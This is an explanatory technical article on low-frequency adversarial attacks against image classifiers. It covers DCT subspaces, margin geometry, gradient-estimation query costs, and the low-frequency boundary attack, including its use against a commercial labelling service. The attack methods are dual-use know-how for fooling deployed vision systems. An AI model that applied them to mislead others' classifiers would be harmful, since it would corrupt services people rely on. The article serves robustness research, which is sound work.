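# Low-frequency adversarial attacks on image classifiers and what they show about decision boundaries

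## What is a low-frequency adversarial attack?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier changes its answer. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat, then labels it a bus after a slight shift in the pixel values. Frequency here means how often a pattern rises and falls across the image. A low-frequency adversarial attack searches for the change only among smooth patterns, meaning broad patches of slightly lighter, darker or tinted colour that fade into one another.

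A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where it switches from one label to another, and an adversarial perturbation moves an image across it. An attack that succeeds with small, smooth perturbations is therefore evidence that the boundary lies close to the image in some smooth direction.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed restricting perturbations to low frequencies for two reasons. First, natural images carry most of their content at low frequencies (JPEG compression depends on this), so the three conjectured that convolutional networks, which classify a picture by sliding small learned filters across it, respond especially to those frequencies. Second, many defences filter out high frequencies before the classifier runs, so a smooth perturbation should pass through. In their tests, the restriction cut the number of queries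 to the target by a factor of two to four, and the perturbations survived JPEG compression. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, supported the premise about images by averaging the frequency content of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and finding it concentrated at the low end.

### Measuring success and size

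Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier h, the attacker wants a new image x′, as close to x as possible, with h(x′) ≠ y. This attack is untargeted because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the classifier has to give a wrong label the attacker picks in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones on ImageNet, the usual large test set, because it has 1,000 classes. For this reason, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, allowed their targeted attacks twice the perturbation size.

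Almost any image will change its label under a large enough perturbation, so a success rate means little without a size limit. Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation, a list of D numbers with one entry for each pixel in each colour channel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Three measures of its size are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
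- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared entry, which equals the squared ℓ2 norm divided by D.

Guo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful once the MSE falls below 0.001. Their images measure 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so D = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528, and an MSE of 0.001 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of √(0.001 × 150,528) ≈ 12.27. If every entry changed by the same amount, that amount would be about 0.032, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At 299 × 299 pixels, the size Sharma and colleagues used, the same MSE corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 16.4. Sharma and colleagues limited untargeted attacks to an ℓ∞ norm of 16/255, which on a 224 × 224 image would permit ℓ2 norms up to 24.3.

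### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the information they require. Brendel and colleagues sorted them into four kinds, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) keeps essentially the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients, meaning how the model's loss (a number that measures its error) responds to a small change in each pixel.
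- In a score-based attack the attacker submits inputs and reads off confidence scores or the loss. Many of these attacks estimate the gradient from the way the scores move.
- In a decision-based attack the attacker gets only the predicted label.
- In a transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the target.

A query is one submission of an input to the target. According to NIST, the main difficulty for attackers who have only scores or labels is keeping the number of queries low. The older term "black-box" means different things in different papers. Guo and colleagues use it for attackers who can query the target, while Sharma and colleagues use it for transfer attacks that make no queries.

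### The discrete cosine transform

To restrict an attack to smooth patterns, the attacker needs a way to split a picture by frequency. The usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses a picture as a sum of cosine waves. Take one colour channel X with d × d pixels, and number its rows m and its columns n from 0 to d − 1. Along a single axis, the wave of frequency j is

$$c_j(m) = N_j \cos\frac{\pi j(2m+1)}{2d}$$

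where N₀ = √(1/d) and N_j = √(2/d) for every other j. Multiplying a wave of frequency j down the picture by one of frequency k across it gives a two-dimensional wave, and the coefficient of that wave is a sum over all the pixels:

$$V_{j,k} = \sum_{m,n} c_j(m)\, X_{m,n}\, c_k(n)$$

In words: lay the wave over the picture, multiply the two pixel by pixel, and add up the products. A large coefficient means that the picture contains a lot of that wave. The coefficient V₀,₀ belongs to a flat pattern and records overall brightness. Frequency 1 is half a wave from edge to edge, frequency 2 a whole one, and so on up to d − 1, where neighbouring pixels alternate. The inverse transform adds the waves back together, each in proportion to its coefficient:

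$$X_{m,n} = \sum_{j,k} c_j(m)\, V_{j,k}\, c_k(n)$$

The factors N scale every wave to length 1. Before scaling, the flat wave along a row of d pixels has length √d and all the others have length √(d/2), so N₀ needs its own value (Strang, 1999, *The Discrete Cosine Transform*). The waves are also at right angles to one another, so the pixel-by-pixel products of any two different waves sum to zero. A transform with both properties is orthonormal, and it amounts to a change of axes. The picture is a fixed arrow in a space of many dimensions. Switching to a different set of perpendicular axes changes the arrow's coordinates, but Pythagoras' theorem still gives the same length.

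For example, a row of two pixels with values 3 and 1 has DCT coefficients (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. The squares of the coefficients add up to 8 + 2 = 10, and the squares of the pixel values add up to the same total, 9 + 1 = 10.

An attacker can therefore set an ℓ2 budget for the coefficients and know that the pixel changes stay within it. The same is not true of the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 12.27 changes every pixel value by 8 brightness steps if it is spread evenly over all pixels and colour channels. If it is instead a single wave that varies along both axes of one colour channel, it changes the values at the wave's peaks by about 28 steps.

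### Building a low-frequency perturbation

Guo and colleagues draw a random low-frequency perturbation as follows:

1. Start with a d × d grid of DCT coefficients for one colour channel, all zero.
2. Fill the top-left corner, the lowest rd × rd frequencies, with random numbers, for example from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Apply the inverse DCT, which turns the grid into a smooth pattern of pixels.
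4. Do the same with fresh random numbers for each remaining channel, and scale the result to the length required.

The number r is the frequency ratio, the fraction of frequencies that the attacker keeps along each axis. Since there are two axes, a share r² of all coefficients remains. The perturbations whose coefficients are zero outside that corner make up the low-frequency subspace. It is a subspace in the mathematical sense: adding two of its members, or rescaling one, never produces a frequency from outside. For a 224 × 224 colour image the sizes are these:

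| Frequency ratio r | Frequencies per axis | Dimensions, three colours | Share of all | Period of the finest wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no restriction) | 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 2 pixels |
| 1/8 | 28 | 2,352 | 1/64 | 17 pixels |
| 1/16 | 14 | 588 | 1/256 | 34 pixels |
| 1/32 | 7 | 147 | 1/1,024 | 75 pixels |

The cutoff for "low frequency" varies in this literature. Sharma and colleagues often keep the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies per axis, a ratio of 0.43, which leaves 18.3% of the coefficients. The finest wave in that set repeats about every 5 pixels, so the perturbation can contain much finer detail than any at r = 1/8.

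An attacker who has gradients does not need to draw the perturbation at random. The attacker can take the DCT of the gradient, set the high-frequency coefficients to zero, and invert the transform. Because the DCT is linear, the result is exactly the gradient with respect to the low-frequency part of the perturbation, so ordinary gradient descent works inside the low-frequency subspace.

Some attacks apply the DCT to small blocks of the picture, as JPEG does. *AdvSplat* (2026) attacks models that build three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and perturbs only the top-left corner of each block's coefficient grid to save queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses a block-wise DCT to pick the starting direction for a decision-based attack. A perturbation restricted to low frequencies within each block can still contain high frequencies across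 the whole picture, because the blocks can meet at hard edges. For example, keeping only the lowest-frequency coefficient in each 8 × 8 block leaves 28 × 28 numbers per channel, the same count as r = 1/8 on the whole picture, but produces a mosaic of flat squares.

Cruder methods can impose nearly the same restriction. An attacker can blur the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, which weakens high frequencies gradually, whereas the DCT mask removes everything above a cutoff. The attacker can also shrink the perturbation to a small grid and enlarge it again, so that it has only as many free values as the small grid has cells. Sharma and colleagues tried both, using a 7 × 7 blurring filter and bilinear resizing, and the success rates followed trends similar to those for the low-frequency DCT mask. The details of the DCT therefore probably don't explain why low-frequency attacks work.

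### Why the cosine transform and not the Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform also splits a picture into waves, but its waves are complex. For the same channel X, and with i for the square root of −1, the coefficient at frequency (u, v) is

$$F_{u,v} = \sum_{m,n} e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/d}\, X_{m,n}$$

a complex number that holds both the strength of a wave and its offset from the corner of the picture. An attacker cannot set these numbers freely. A perturbation has to be real, and Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, spell out the condition: the coefficient at (u, v) must be the complex conjugate of the one at (d − u, d − v). Fourier perturbations thus come in matched pairs of coefficients, whereas each DCT coefficient is one real number that the attacker can choose on its own.

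The Fourier transform also handles the edges of a picture poorly. It implicitly treats the picture as one tile in an endless repeating pattern, so the right edge of each tile meets the left edge of the next. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the example of a ramp, a signal that rises steadily from left to right. Repeating the ramp produces a sawtooth with a sudden drop at each join, and the drops add high frequencies that the ramp itself does not have. The DCT in effect places a mirror image beside the signal before repeating it, so the edges meet at the same height and the coefficients fall off faster. Strang adds that for signals whose neighbouring values are strongly correlated, as pixels usually are, the DCT's waves are close to the best possible basis for compression. JPEG uses the DCT, and Guo and colleagues had JPEG in mind.

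Fourier waves have one advantage, which is that they fit the way convolutional networks compute. Convolution applies the same filter at every position, and if the filter wraps around at the edges, a Fourier wave keeps its frequency when it passes through. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that for a stack of such layers, with stride 1 and no non-linear steps between them, the input direction that disturbs the output most can always be a single Fourier wave. Real networks are not linear, so this result is only a guide, but it helps explain why studies that map a network's sensitivity to each frequency tend to use Fourier waves, while most of the attacks use the DCT.

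### How the sign operator lets high frequencies back in

Many attacks work under an ℓ∞ limit, which means no pixel can change by more than ε. To raise the loss J as fast as possible within that limit, the attacker increases each pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and decreases it by ε where the gradient is negative. The perturbation is then δ = ε · sign(∇J). Iterative attacks repeat this step in smaller increments.

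Taking the sign of a low-frequency wave adds high frequencies, because it turns the smooth wave into a square wave with abrupt jumps. For a wave along one axis, 8/π² of the energy, about 81%, stays at the original frequency, and the rest goes to odd multiples of it. For a wave along both axes, the share that stays is 0.81², about 66%. At r = 1/8 on a 224-pixel image, the attacker means to keep only the lowest 28 frequencies on each axis. A wave at frequency 10 on each axis has its first overtones at 30, so about a third of its energy falls outside that range. Waves of very low frequency lose less, because several of their overtones are still within the range.

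Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note this leakage in their own ℓ∞ attacks and accept it to stay compatible with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Sharma and colleagues apply their mask after the optimisation as well as during it. This removes the leaked high frequencies but can push the perturbation over the size limit. For example, the lowest-frequency component of a square wave of height ε peaks at 4ε/π, about 27% over the limit. Clipping those peaks would put some high frequencies back.

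Under an ℓ2 limit, a low-frequency perturbation stays low-frequency because the attacker only rescales the filtered gradient. This makes ℓ2 better suited to measuring the distance to the decision boundary within a frequency band. Under an ℓ∞ limit, frequencies outside the band can enter the perturbation, and they may account for part of a "low-frequency" attack's success rate.

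## Why should searching fewer directions make an attack cheaper?

An attacker who keeps to r = 1/8 on a 224 × 224 colour image gives up 98.4% of the available dimensions. The shortest adversarial perturbation then gets longer, or at best stays the same, because an unrestricted attacker could use every low-frequency perturbation too. However, the search may be shorter. The size of both effects depends on how much of the gradient lies inside the low-frequency subspace, and for a flat boundary both can be calculated with simple geometry.

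### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose that near the image x the classifier compares the correct label with one rival through a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, and switches label where f = 0. The boundary is then a flat surface, and the gradient w points at right angles to it. The shortest route to the boundary runs along w and has length

$$M = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is the full margin.

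Now let the attacker move only within a subspace S. Split w into a part inside S, written P_S w, and a remainder perpendicular to S. A perturbation δ in S changes f by w·δ, and the remainder contributes nothing to that product, so the attacker's best direction is P_S w. The margin in the subspace is

$$M_S = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert P_S w\rVert} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert P_S w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

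The captured gradient share α is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in S. If α = 1, restricting the search to S doesn't lengthen the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, but if α = 0, no perturbation in S reaches it.

In a two-pixel image, for example, the boundary might be 3 units away in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An attacker who can change only the first pixel captures a share α = 0.6² = 0.36 and has to move 3/0.6 = 5 units to reach it.

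If the gradient is known, α is easy to compute for a low-frequency subspace. The DCT preserves lengths, so α is the sum of the gradient's squared DCT coefficients in the low-frequency corner divided by the sum of all its squared DCT coefficients.

### Random subspaces

A random subspace gives a baseline. The gradient's squared length is the sum of its squared components along the d axes of the full space, so m perpendicular axes chosen at random account for m/d of it on average. α is therefore about m/d, and the margin grows by a factor of about √(d/m).

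Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already found a factor proportional to √d between random and worst-case noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the version for subspaces of any dimension m. For a linear classifier with L classes, they show that

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;M \;\le\; M_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;M$$

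with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)p. Here p is a small number that one can choose, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on p and m. Both approach 1 as m grows. With L = 1,000 classes, m = 2,352 (the size of the subspace at r = 1/8) and p = 10⁻⁵, the theorem puts the margin between 7.5 and 8.6 times the full margin, with 98% probability. The simple formula gives √64 = 8.

Real networks have curved boundaries, and the theorem extends to them only if the curvature is small. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measure curvature using the largest ball that touches the boundary between two classes at a given point without crossing it. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, on either side, determines the curvature. For large m, their condition requires this radius to be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, or 320 times at m/d = 1/64. The radius must be this large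 because a perturbation in a small subspace moves mostly parallel to the boundary, and the boundary's departure from flatness grows with the square of the distance moved. Under this condition, the √(d/m) law holds with looser constants, 0.875 in the lower bound and 1.45 in the upper. Only boundaries between the image's own class and nearby classes have to satisfy the condition, and sharp corners where two of these boundaries meet don't affect the result.

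The test of the law used 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. It compared the shortest adversarial perturbations found with and without the restriction to that subspace. The restricted length was divided by the unrestricted length and then by √(d/m), so the result would be 1 if the law were exact. The networks included LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and two larger VGG networks trained on ImageNet.

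| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Individual images vary more than these averages suggest. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation is 0.34 for the MNIST digits, where the subspace has only about 8 dimensions, but 0.06 and 0.08 for the ImageNet networks. The law holds well enough that the boundaries must be close to flat, at least in random directions and out to about ten times the margin, which is how far an attack has to go in the smallest of these subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looks nearly straight except at the corners.

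One of their demonstrations used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" instead of random directions, with d/m equal to 228. Under the random-subspace law, the margin in this subspace would be about 15 times the margin in the full space. The attack succeeded with a perturbation that was still too faint to see.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the same law on success rates. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet images, letting the attack change only a random subset of m of the d pixel values. They plotted the success rate against the ℓ2 budget ε for different subset sizes. When they multiplied each budget by √(m/d), the curves nearly coincided, as the flat-boundary formula predicts. Under an ℓ∞ limit the right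 factor was m/d, so an attack restricted to 1/64 of the pixel values needs a budget 64 times larger under an ℓ∞ limit but only 8 times larger under an ℓ2 limit. Over the budgets they tried, success fell sharply only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the pixel values.

For subspaces that an attacker chooses deliberately, the share α matters more than the dimension. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a lower bound on the fraction of images that an attacker can push across the boundary by moving only within a given subspace. (Their α is the length of the captured part of the gradient, which is √α here.) With a flat boundary and a budget ε, the attacker succeeds on every image whose full margin is at most √α·ε. With a curved boundary, they guarantee success for margins up to half that, except on a small fraction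 of images where the subspace captures too little of the gradient or the gradient is too weak. The guarantee holds only up to a maximum ε, which is lower if the gradient changes quickly from place to place. Some such limit is unavoidable, because if the wrong label occupies only a ball, an attacker restricted to a few dimensions can miss it entirely.

Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed the bounds experimentally on small networks, including one that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8. They tested random subspaces and the single direction in which the gradients of many images vary most, but not frequency subspaces.

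### From distance to queries

An attacker with access to gradients can compute P_S w and move the image in that direction, but one who can only query the model has to find a useful direction by trial and error. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) defines the task as using a limited number of queries to find a unit vector whose dot product with the true gradient is as large as possible on average.

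An attack can succeed with a crude estimate of the gradient. In one experiment, a one-step ℓ∞ attack on 1,000 ImageNet images used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the entries and random signs for the rest. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

How much a query reveals depends on the overlap between the direction the attacker tries and the unit gradient g. Over any full set of d perpendicular directions, the squared overlaps add up to 1. A random direction in the full space therefore has an expected squared overlap of 1/d. Inside S only the captured part of g counts. Its squared length is α, and m directions share it, so a random direction in S has an expected squared overlap of α/m. The gain is the ratio of the two:

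$$\text{gain} = \frac{\alpha/m}{1/d} = \frac{\alpha d}{m}$$

For a random subspace, α is about m/d and the gain is 1, so reducing the number of dimensions does not help by itself. The attacker has fewer directions to search, but each is no more informative than before, and the boundary is now √(d/m) times farther away. The attacker gains only if the subspace captures more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would. Even then, the gain cannot exceed d/m, because α cannot exceed 1.

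Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, provide the step from overlap to number of queries. Their attack sees only labels. It starts from a point on the decision boundary, tries B small steps in random perpendicular directions within the subspace, and notes which side of the boundary each one lands on. Adding up the steps, with a minus sign for those that land on the wrong side, gives an estimate of the gradient. As the steps become very small, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is

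$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha B}{m}}$$

where c lies between 2/π and 1 and hardly changes with m once m is large. To reach a given similarity the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m/α, or to d without the restriction. So the gain αd/m is also the factor by which the restriction cuts the cost of a gradient estimate.

With 100 queries in the full space of a 224 × 224 image, the similarity is about 0.02. In a subspace one-sixteenth that size, Li and colleagues could capture half the gradient's length, which means α = 0.25 and a gain of 4. The similarity should rise by the square root of the gain, doubling to 0.04. They report about 0.06, somewhat better than their formula gives.

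*Subspace Attack* (2019) varied the dimension m of the search space and found that above m = 500 the failure rate and the query counts barely changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack problem has a lower dimension than the number of pixels suggests. But the result doesn't show that having fewer dimensions helps in itself, because a gain of 1 predicts the same plateau for any set of directions that has no special relation to the gradient. An attacker who makes a few hundred queries explores at most a few hundred directions, so offering more of them changes little.

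Ilyas and colleagues reached a matching conclusion using statistics. They showed that a leading query attack of the time, which estimates the gradient by averaging over random directions, performs almost as well as least-squares estimation. They also showed that least squares is optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, so doing better requires prior knowledge. One useful piece they found is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. Restricting an attack to low frequencies relies on that similarity.

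Restricting the search to S has a drawback, since an estimate that stays inside S can never have a similarity above √α. *SurFree* (2020), which introduces a label-only attack, describes how reducing the dimension makes the distortion fall faster but level off at a higher value. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on α.

### How much of the gradient is low-frequency?

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment that can be used to estimate α. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet images, first over all dimensions and then with the gradient restricted to low frequencies. This white-box attack looks for a small perturbation by gradient descent on a sum of two terms. One term falls to zero when some wrong label scores higher than the correct one, and the other penalises the size of the perturbation. Because the attacker has gradients, the size of the perturbation it finds reflects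 the distance to the boundary rather than the difficulty of the search.

They report average MSEs and success rates. The other columns below are calculated from the flat-boundary formula, with α estimated as the unrestricted MSE divided by the restricted MSE.

| Frequency ratio r | Success | Average MSE | Growth in norm | Growth for a random subspace | Estimated α | α by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
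| 1 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 1/16 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 16 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 1/32 | 56% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 32 | none | 0.001 |

At r = 1/8, the attacker keeps 1.6% of the dimensions and about 40% of the gradient's squared norm, so the perturbation's norm grows from about 2.0 to 3.2. That is still an average of about 2 brightness steps per entry. Searching a random subspace of the same size would raise the average MSE to about 0.0018, above the limit of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues set for a successful attack.

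The estimated gain at r = 1/8 is 0.40 × 64, or about 26. Suppose an attacker reads exact confidence scores and tries 2,352 perpendicular directions. In the low-frequency subspace, these directions recover all of the gradient that the subspace captures, giving a similarity of √0.40 ≈ 0.63 to the full gradient. The same number of random directions in the full space gives about 0.125. An unrestricted attacker would need about 60,000 queries per estimate to reach 0.63. The reduction in queries for complete attacks is much smaller, a factor of two to four in Guo and colleagues' tests, partly because these attacks also use queries for purposes other than estimating gradients.

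About 60% of the squared gradient lies outside the subspace, so the shortest route to the boundary has a large component at higher frequencies. But that component is spread over the other 148,176 dimensions, and each low-frequency dimension holds, on average, about 42 times as much of the squared gradient as each of those. An attacker who has to guess directions therefore does better among the low frequencies, though one who can see the gradient has good reason to use the higher frequencies too.

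These values of α are rough, and there are several reasons to suspect that 0.40 is too high:

- It is a ratio of averages over many images. Images with large margins dominate an average MSE, and α may vary a great deal from one image to the next.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack finds a short perturbation, which need not be the shortest. If it falls further short in 150,528 dimensions than in 2,352, the restriction looks cheaper than it is.
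- Each image has boundaries with many other classes. When the restricted attacker finds the nearest boundary hard to reach, another class may have a boundary that lies better for smooth perturbations. The estimate then overstates how much of the gradient towards the nearest boundary is smooth.

Failed attacks also distort the average MSE at the smaller ratios, because the average excludes them. The average is slightly lower at r = 1/32 than at r = 1/16, although every perturbation available at 1/32 is also available at 1/16. It can fall only because the hardest images are excluded, so the last row gives no usable estimate of α. The 4.5% failure rate at r = 1/16 probably inflates the estimate there too.

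Other measurements also show that smooth patterns make up a disproportionate share of the gradient, but they differ on how large that share is. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the gradient over square tiles and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original. This averaging projects the gradient onto the subspace of patterns that are constant within each tile, so the similarity equals √α for that subspace. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, it stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

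Li and colleagues' share of 0.25 is harder to reconcile with 0.40. One of their subspaces is the low-frequency DCT subspace at r = 1/4, which contains the one at r = 1/8 and so must capture at least as much of any gradient. If their figure applies to that subspace, the share at r = 1/8 on their network was at most 0.25. The gradients may differ because Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. A share of 0.25 at r = 1/8 would still be 16 times the chance level.

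Attack designers have since relied on this concentration. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), an attack that uses confidence scores, still draws its noise from the lowest 6.25% of DCT coefficients (9,408 dimensions, or r = 1/4). The paper's reason is that these coefficients contain gradient information, and it cites Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues for this.

Only tests of other frequency bands can show how much of the advantage comes from the frequencies being low and how much comes from some other property of the subspace.

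### A check against random noise

Before running any attack, Guo and colleagues tested random noise. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they drew noise of a fixed norm from a low-frequency subspace, added it to the image, and recorded whether a ResNet-50's prediction changed. They repeated this for different norms and ratios r. Unrestricted noise (r = 1) changed the fewest predictions at every norm, and noise at about r = 1/8 changed the most.

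The flat-boundary model makes a prediction here as well. Noise in a random direction within S has a typical overlap of √(α/m) with the unit gradient, so to reach the boundary it needs a norm of about

$$M\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{\alpha}}$$

In the full space this is √150,528, or about 388 times the margin. With the estimates of α from the Carlini–Wagner experiment, it falls to 77 times the margin at r = 1/8 and 58 times at r = 1/16. The model correctly predicts the largest difference, that unrestricted noise does far worse than noise at either value of r. But it also predicts that r = 1/16 should beat r = 1/8, which did not happen.

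One possible explanation is that α at r = 1/16 is really lower than 0.17. It would have to be about 0.10 for the two ratios to tie. The missing failures could account for the difference if the 4.5% of images on which the attack failed needed an average MSE of about 0.0028, 17 times the average for the successes. That is a lot, but the attack that failed on them was a white-box attack.

If α is truly that low, the network's gradient is not strongest at the very lowest frequencies. For r = 1/8 to do better than r = 1/16, the waves between the two cutoffs, with periods of about 17 to 34 pixels, must hold more of the squared gradient per dimension than the broader waves below the lower cutoff. This would not be very surprising, because the broadest waves resemble changes in lighting, which are common in the ordinary photographs used to train the network.

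The flat-boundary model may also fail at these distances. The tests on random subspaces reached about ten margins, and random noise has to go much farther. With an average full margin of about 2.0, the model predicts that the noise needs a norm of about 157 at r = 1/8 and 119 at r = 1/16. Guo and colleagues compared the ratios using norms of 20 or less. At those norms the model predicts almost no successes for an image with an average margin, so the images on which noise worked must have been unusually close to a boundary or had boundaries that curve towards them. An α averaged over all images may not describe either kind well.

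The noise experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measures the combined effect of α, the margins and the curvature. Measuring the margin separately in each frequency band would show whether the gradient peaks above the lowest frequencies.

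## How do attacks that see only the predicted label use low frequencies?

When the target returns just a label, the attacker learns from each query only whether the classifier still gets the image wrong. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it closer to the original, checking the label along the way. Most of these attacks use random noise to choose the next move, and the low-frequency versions draw that noise from the low-frequency subspace.

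### The boundary attack

The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced, is an early and simple example. Guo and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Start from random noise that the classifier mislabels, and use a ten-step binary search along the line to the original image to get close to the boundary.
2. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the current image.
3. Project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image, so that the distance doesn't grow.
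4. Contract slightly towards the original.
5. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back and draw new noise.

The attack adjusts the sizes of the noise step and the contraction, taking larger steps when it has recently kept many images. Every image it keeps is adversarial, so the attacker can stop at any time, and further queries only shrink the perturbation.

The low-frequency version changes the second step by drawing the noise from the lowest rd × rd DCT frequencies instead of all of them.

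The flat-boundary model shows why the attack then keeps more of its steps. Let the boundary lie at distance M from the original, and let the current image sit on it at distance R. A noise step of length sR in a unit direction u carries the image a distance sR(u·g) past the boundary, where g is the unit vector pointing straight towards it. Projecting back onto the sphere gives up about Ms²/2 of that, and contracting by a fraction t gives up about Mt. For small steps, the label therefore stays wrong if

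$$u\cdot g \;>\; \frac{M}{R}\left(\frac{t}{s}+\frac{s}{2}\right)$$

The overlap u·g is random and negative half the time. Its typical size is 0.0026 in the full space of a 224 × 224 image and, with the earlier estimate of α, 0.013 at r = 1/8. Guo and colleagues set s = 0.2 for the low-frequency version and started with t = 0.01. With an average margin of 2.0 and R = 12.27, the distance at which they count an attack as successful, a step needs an overlap of about 0.024. About 3% of low-frequency steps would have an overlap that large, and practically no steps in the full space would.

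An attacker who isn't restricted to low frequencies has to take much shorter steps. For a contraction t, the best noise step is s = √(2t), and the largest contraction the attacker can then use grows with the square of the typical overlap. Restricting the attack to low frequencies should therefore multiply progress per step by the gain αd/m, which is about 26 at r = 1/8.

### How many queries it saves, and a confound

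Guo and colleagues found that restricting the boundary attack to low frequencies reduced the number of queries it needed against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The median number of queries needed to bring the mean squared error below 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. They also set a stricter target, an average ℓ2 norm of 6.98, to match the published result of Opt-attack, an earlier label-only attack. The original boundary attack reached this target in an average of 14,217 queries and the low-frequency version in 2,926, compared with 71,100 for Opt-attack.

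Part of this saving may come from making fewer queries per iteration rather than from using low frequencies. The original attack makes two queries per iteration, one after the noise step and one after the contraction. The low-frequency version fixes the size of the noise step and makes only one query. Counted in iterations instead of queries, the medians are 2,010 for the original attack and 1,128 for the low-frequency version, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3.6. The ratio of the averages falls from 4.9 to 2.4.

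The one-query version may itself depend on the low-frequency restriction, in which case the restriction also deserves credit for that half of the saving. By the calculation above, a fixed noise step of 0.2 would almost never work near the original image in the full space. Guo and colleagues did not report the obvious control, an unrestricted attack with a smaller fixed step and one query per iteration.

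Even the larger ratios are far below 26. The fixed step is probably too long late in the attack, which wastes queries. The estimate of α also comes from a white-box attack that moves toward a nearby boundary. The boundary attack starts from random noise and may reach a different part of the boundary, where the gradient could be less smooth.

Guo and colleagues also tried both versions on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. On one photograph of a dog, the low-frequency version changed the top label from "dog breed" to "close-up". Its perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the original version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. This single demonstration shows that the attack can work on a system whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know.

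### Choosing the frequency ratio for each image

The best r seems to differ from image to image, so Guo and colleagues use a bandit method called Hyperband to choose it. They start parallel runs of the attack at r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Every 500 iterations, Hyperband stops the less successful half of the runs, until one value of r is left.

When r was the same for all images, no single value worked well throughout the attack. The average MSE dropped quickly at higher ratios but stalled after about 2,500 iterations, while at lower ratios it fell slowly but eventually reached a low value. With Hyperband, the MSE fell quickly at first and kept falling.

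This is the reverse of the expected trade-off, in which searching a smaller subspace is quicker but ends with a larger perturbation. The fixed noise step could explain the stall. Even with no contraction, a step of 0.2 requires an overlap of 0.1 × M/R, which rises as the image gets closer to the original. Typical overlaps are smaller in the larger subspaces, so those runs sooner reach the point where nearly every step fails.

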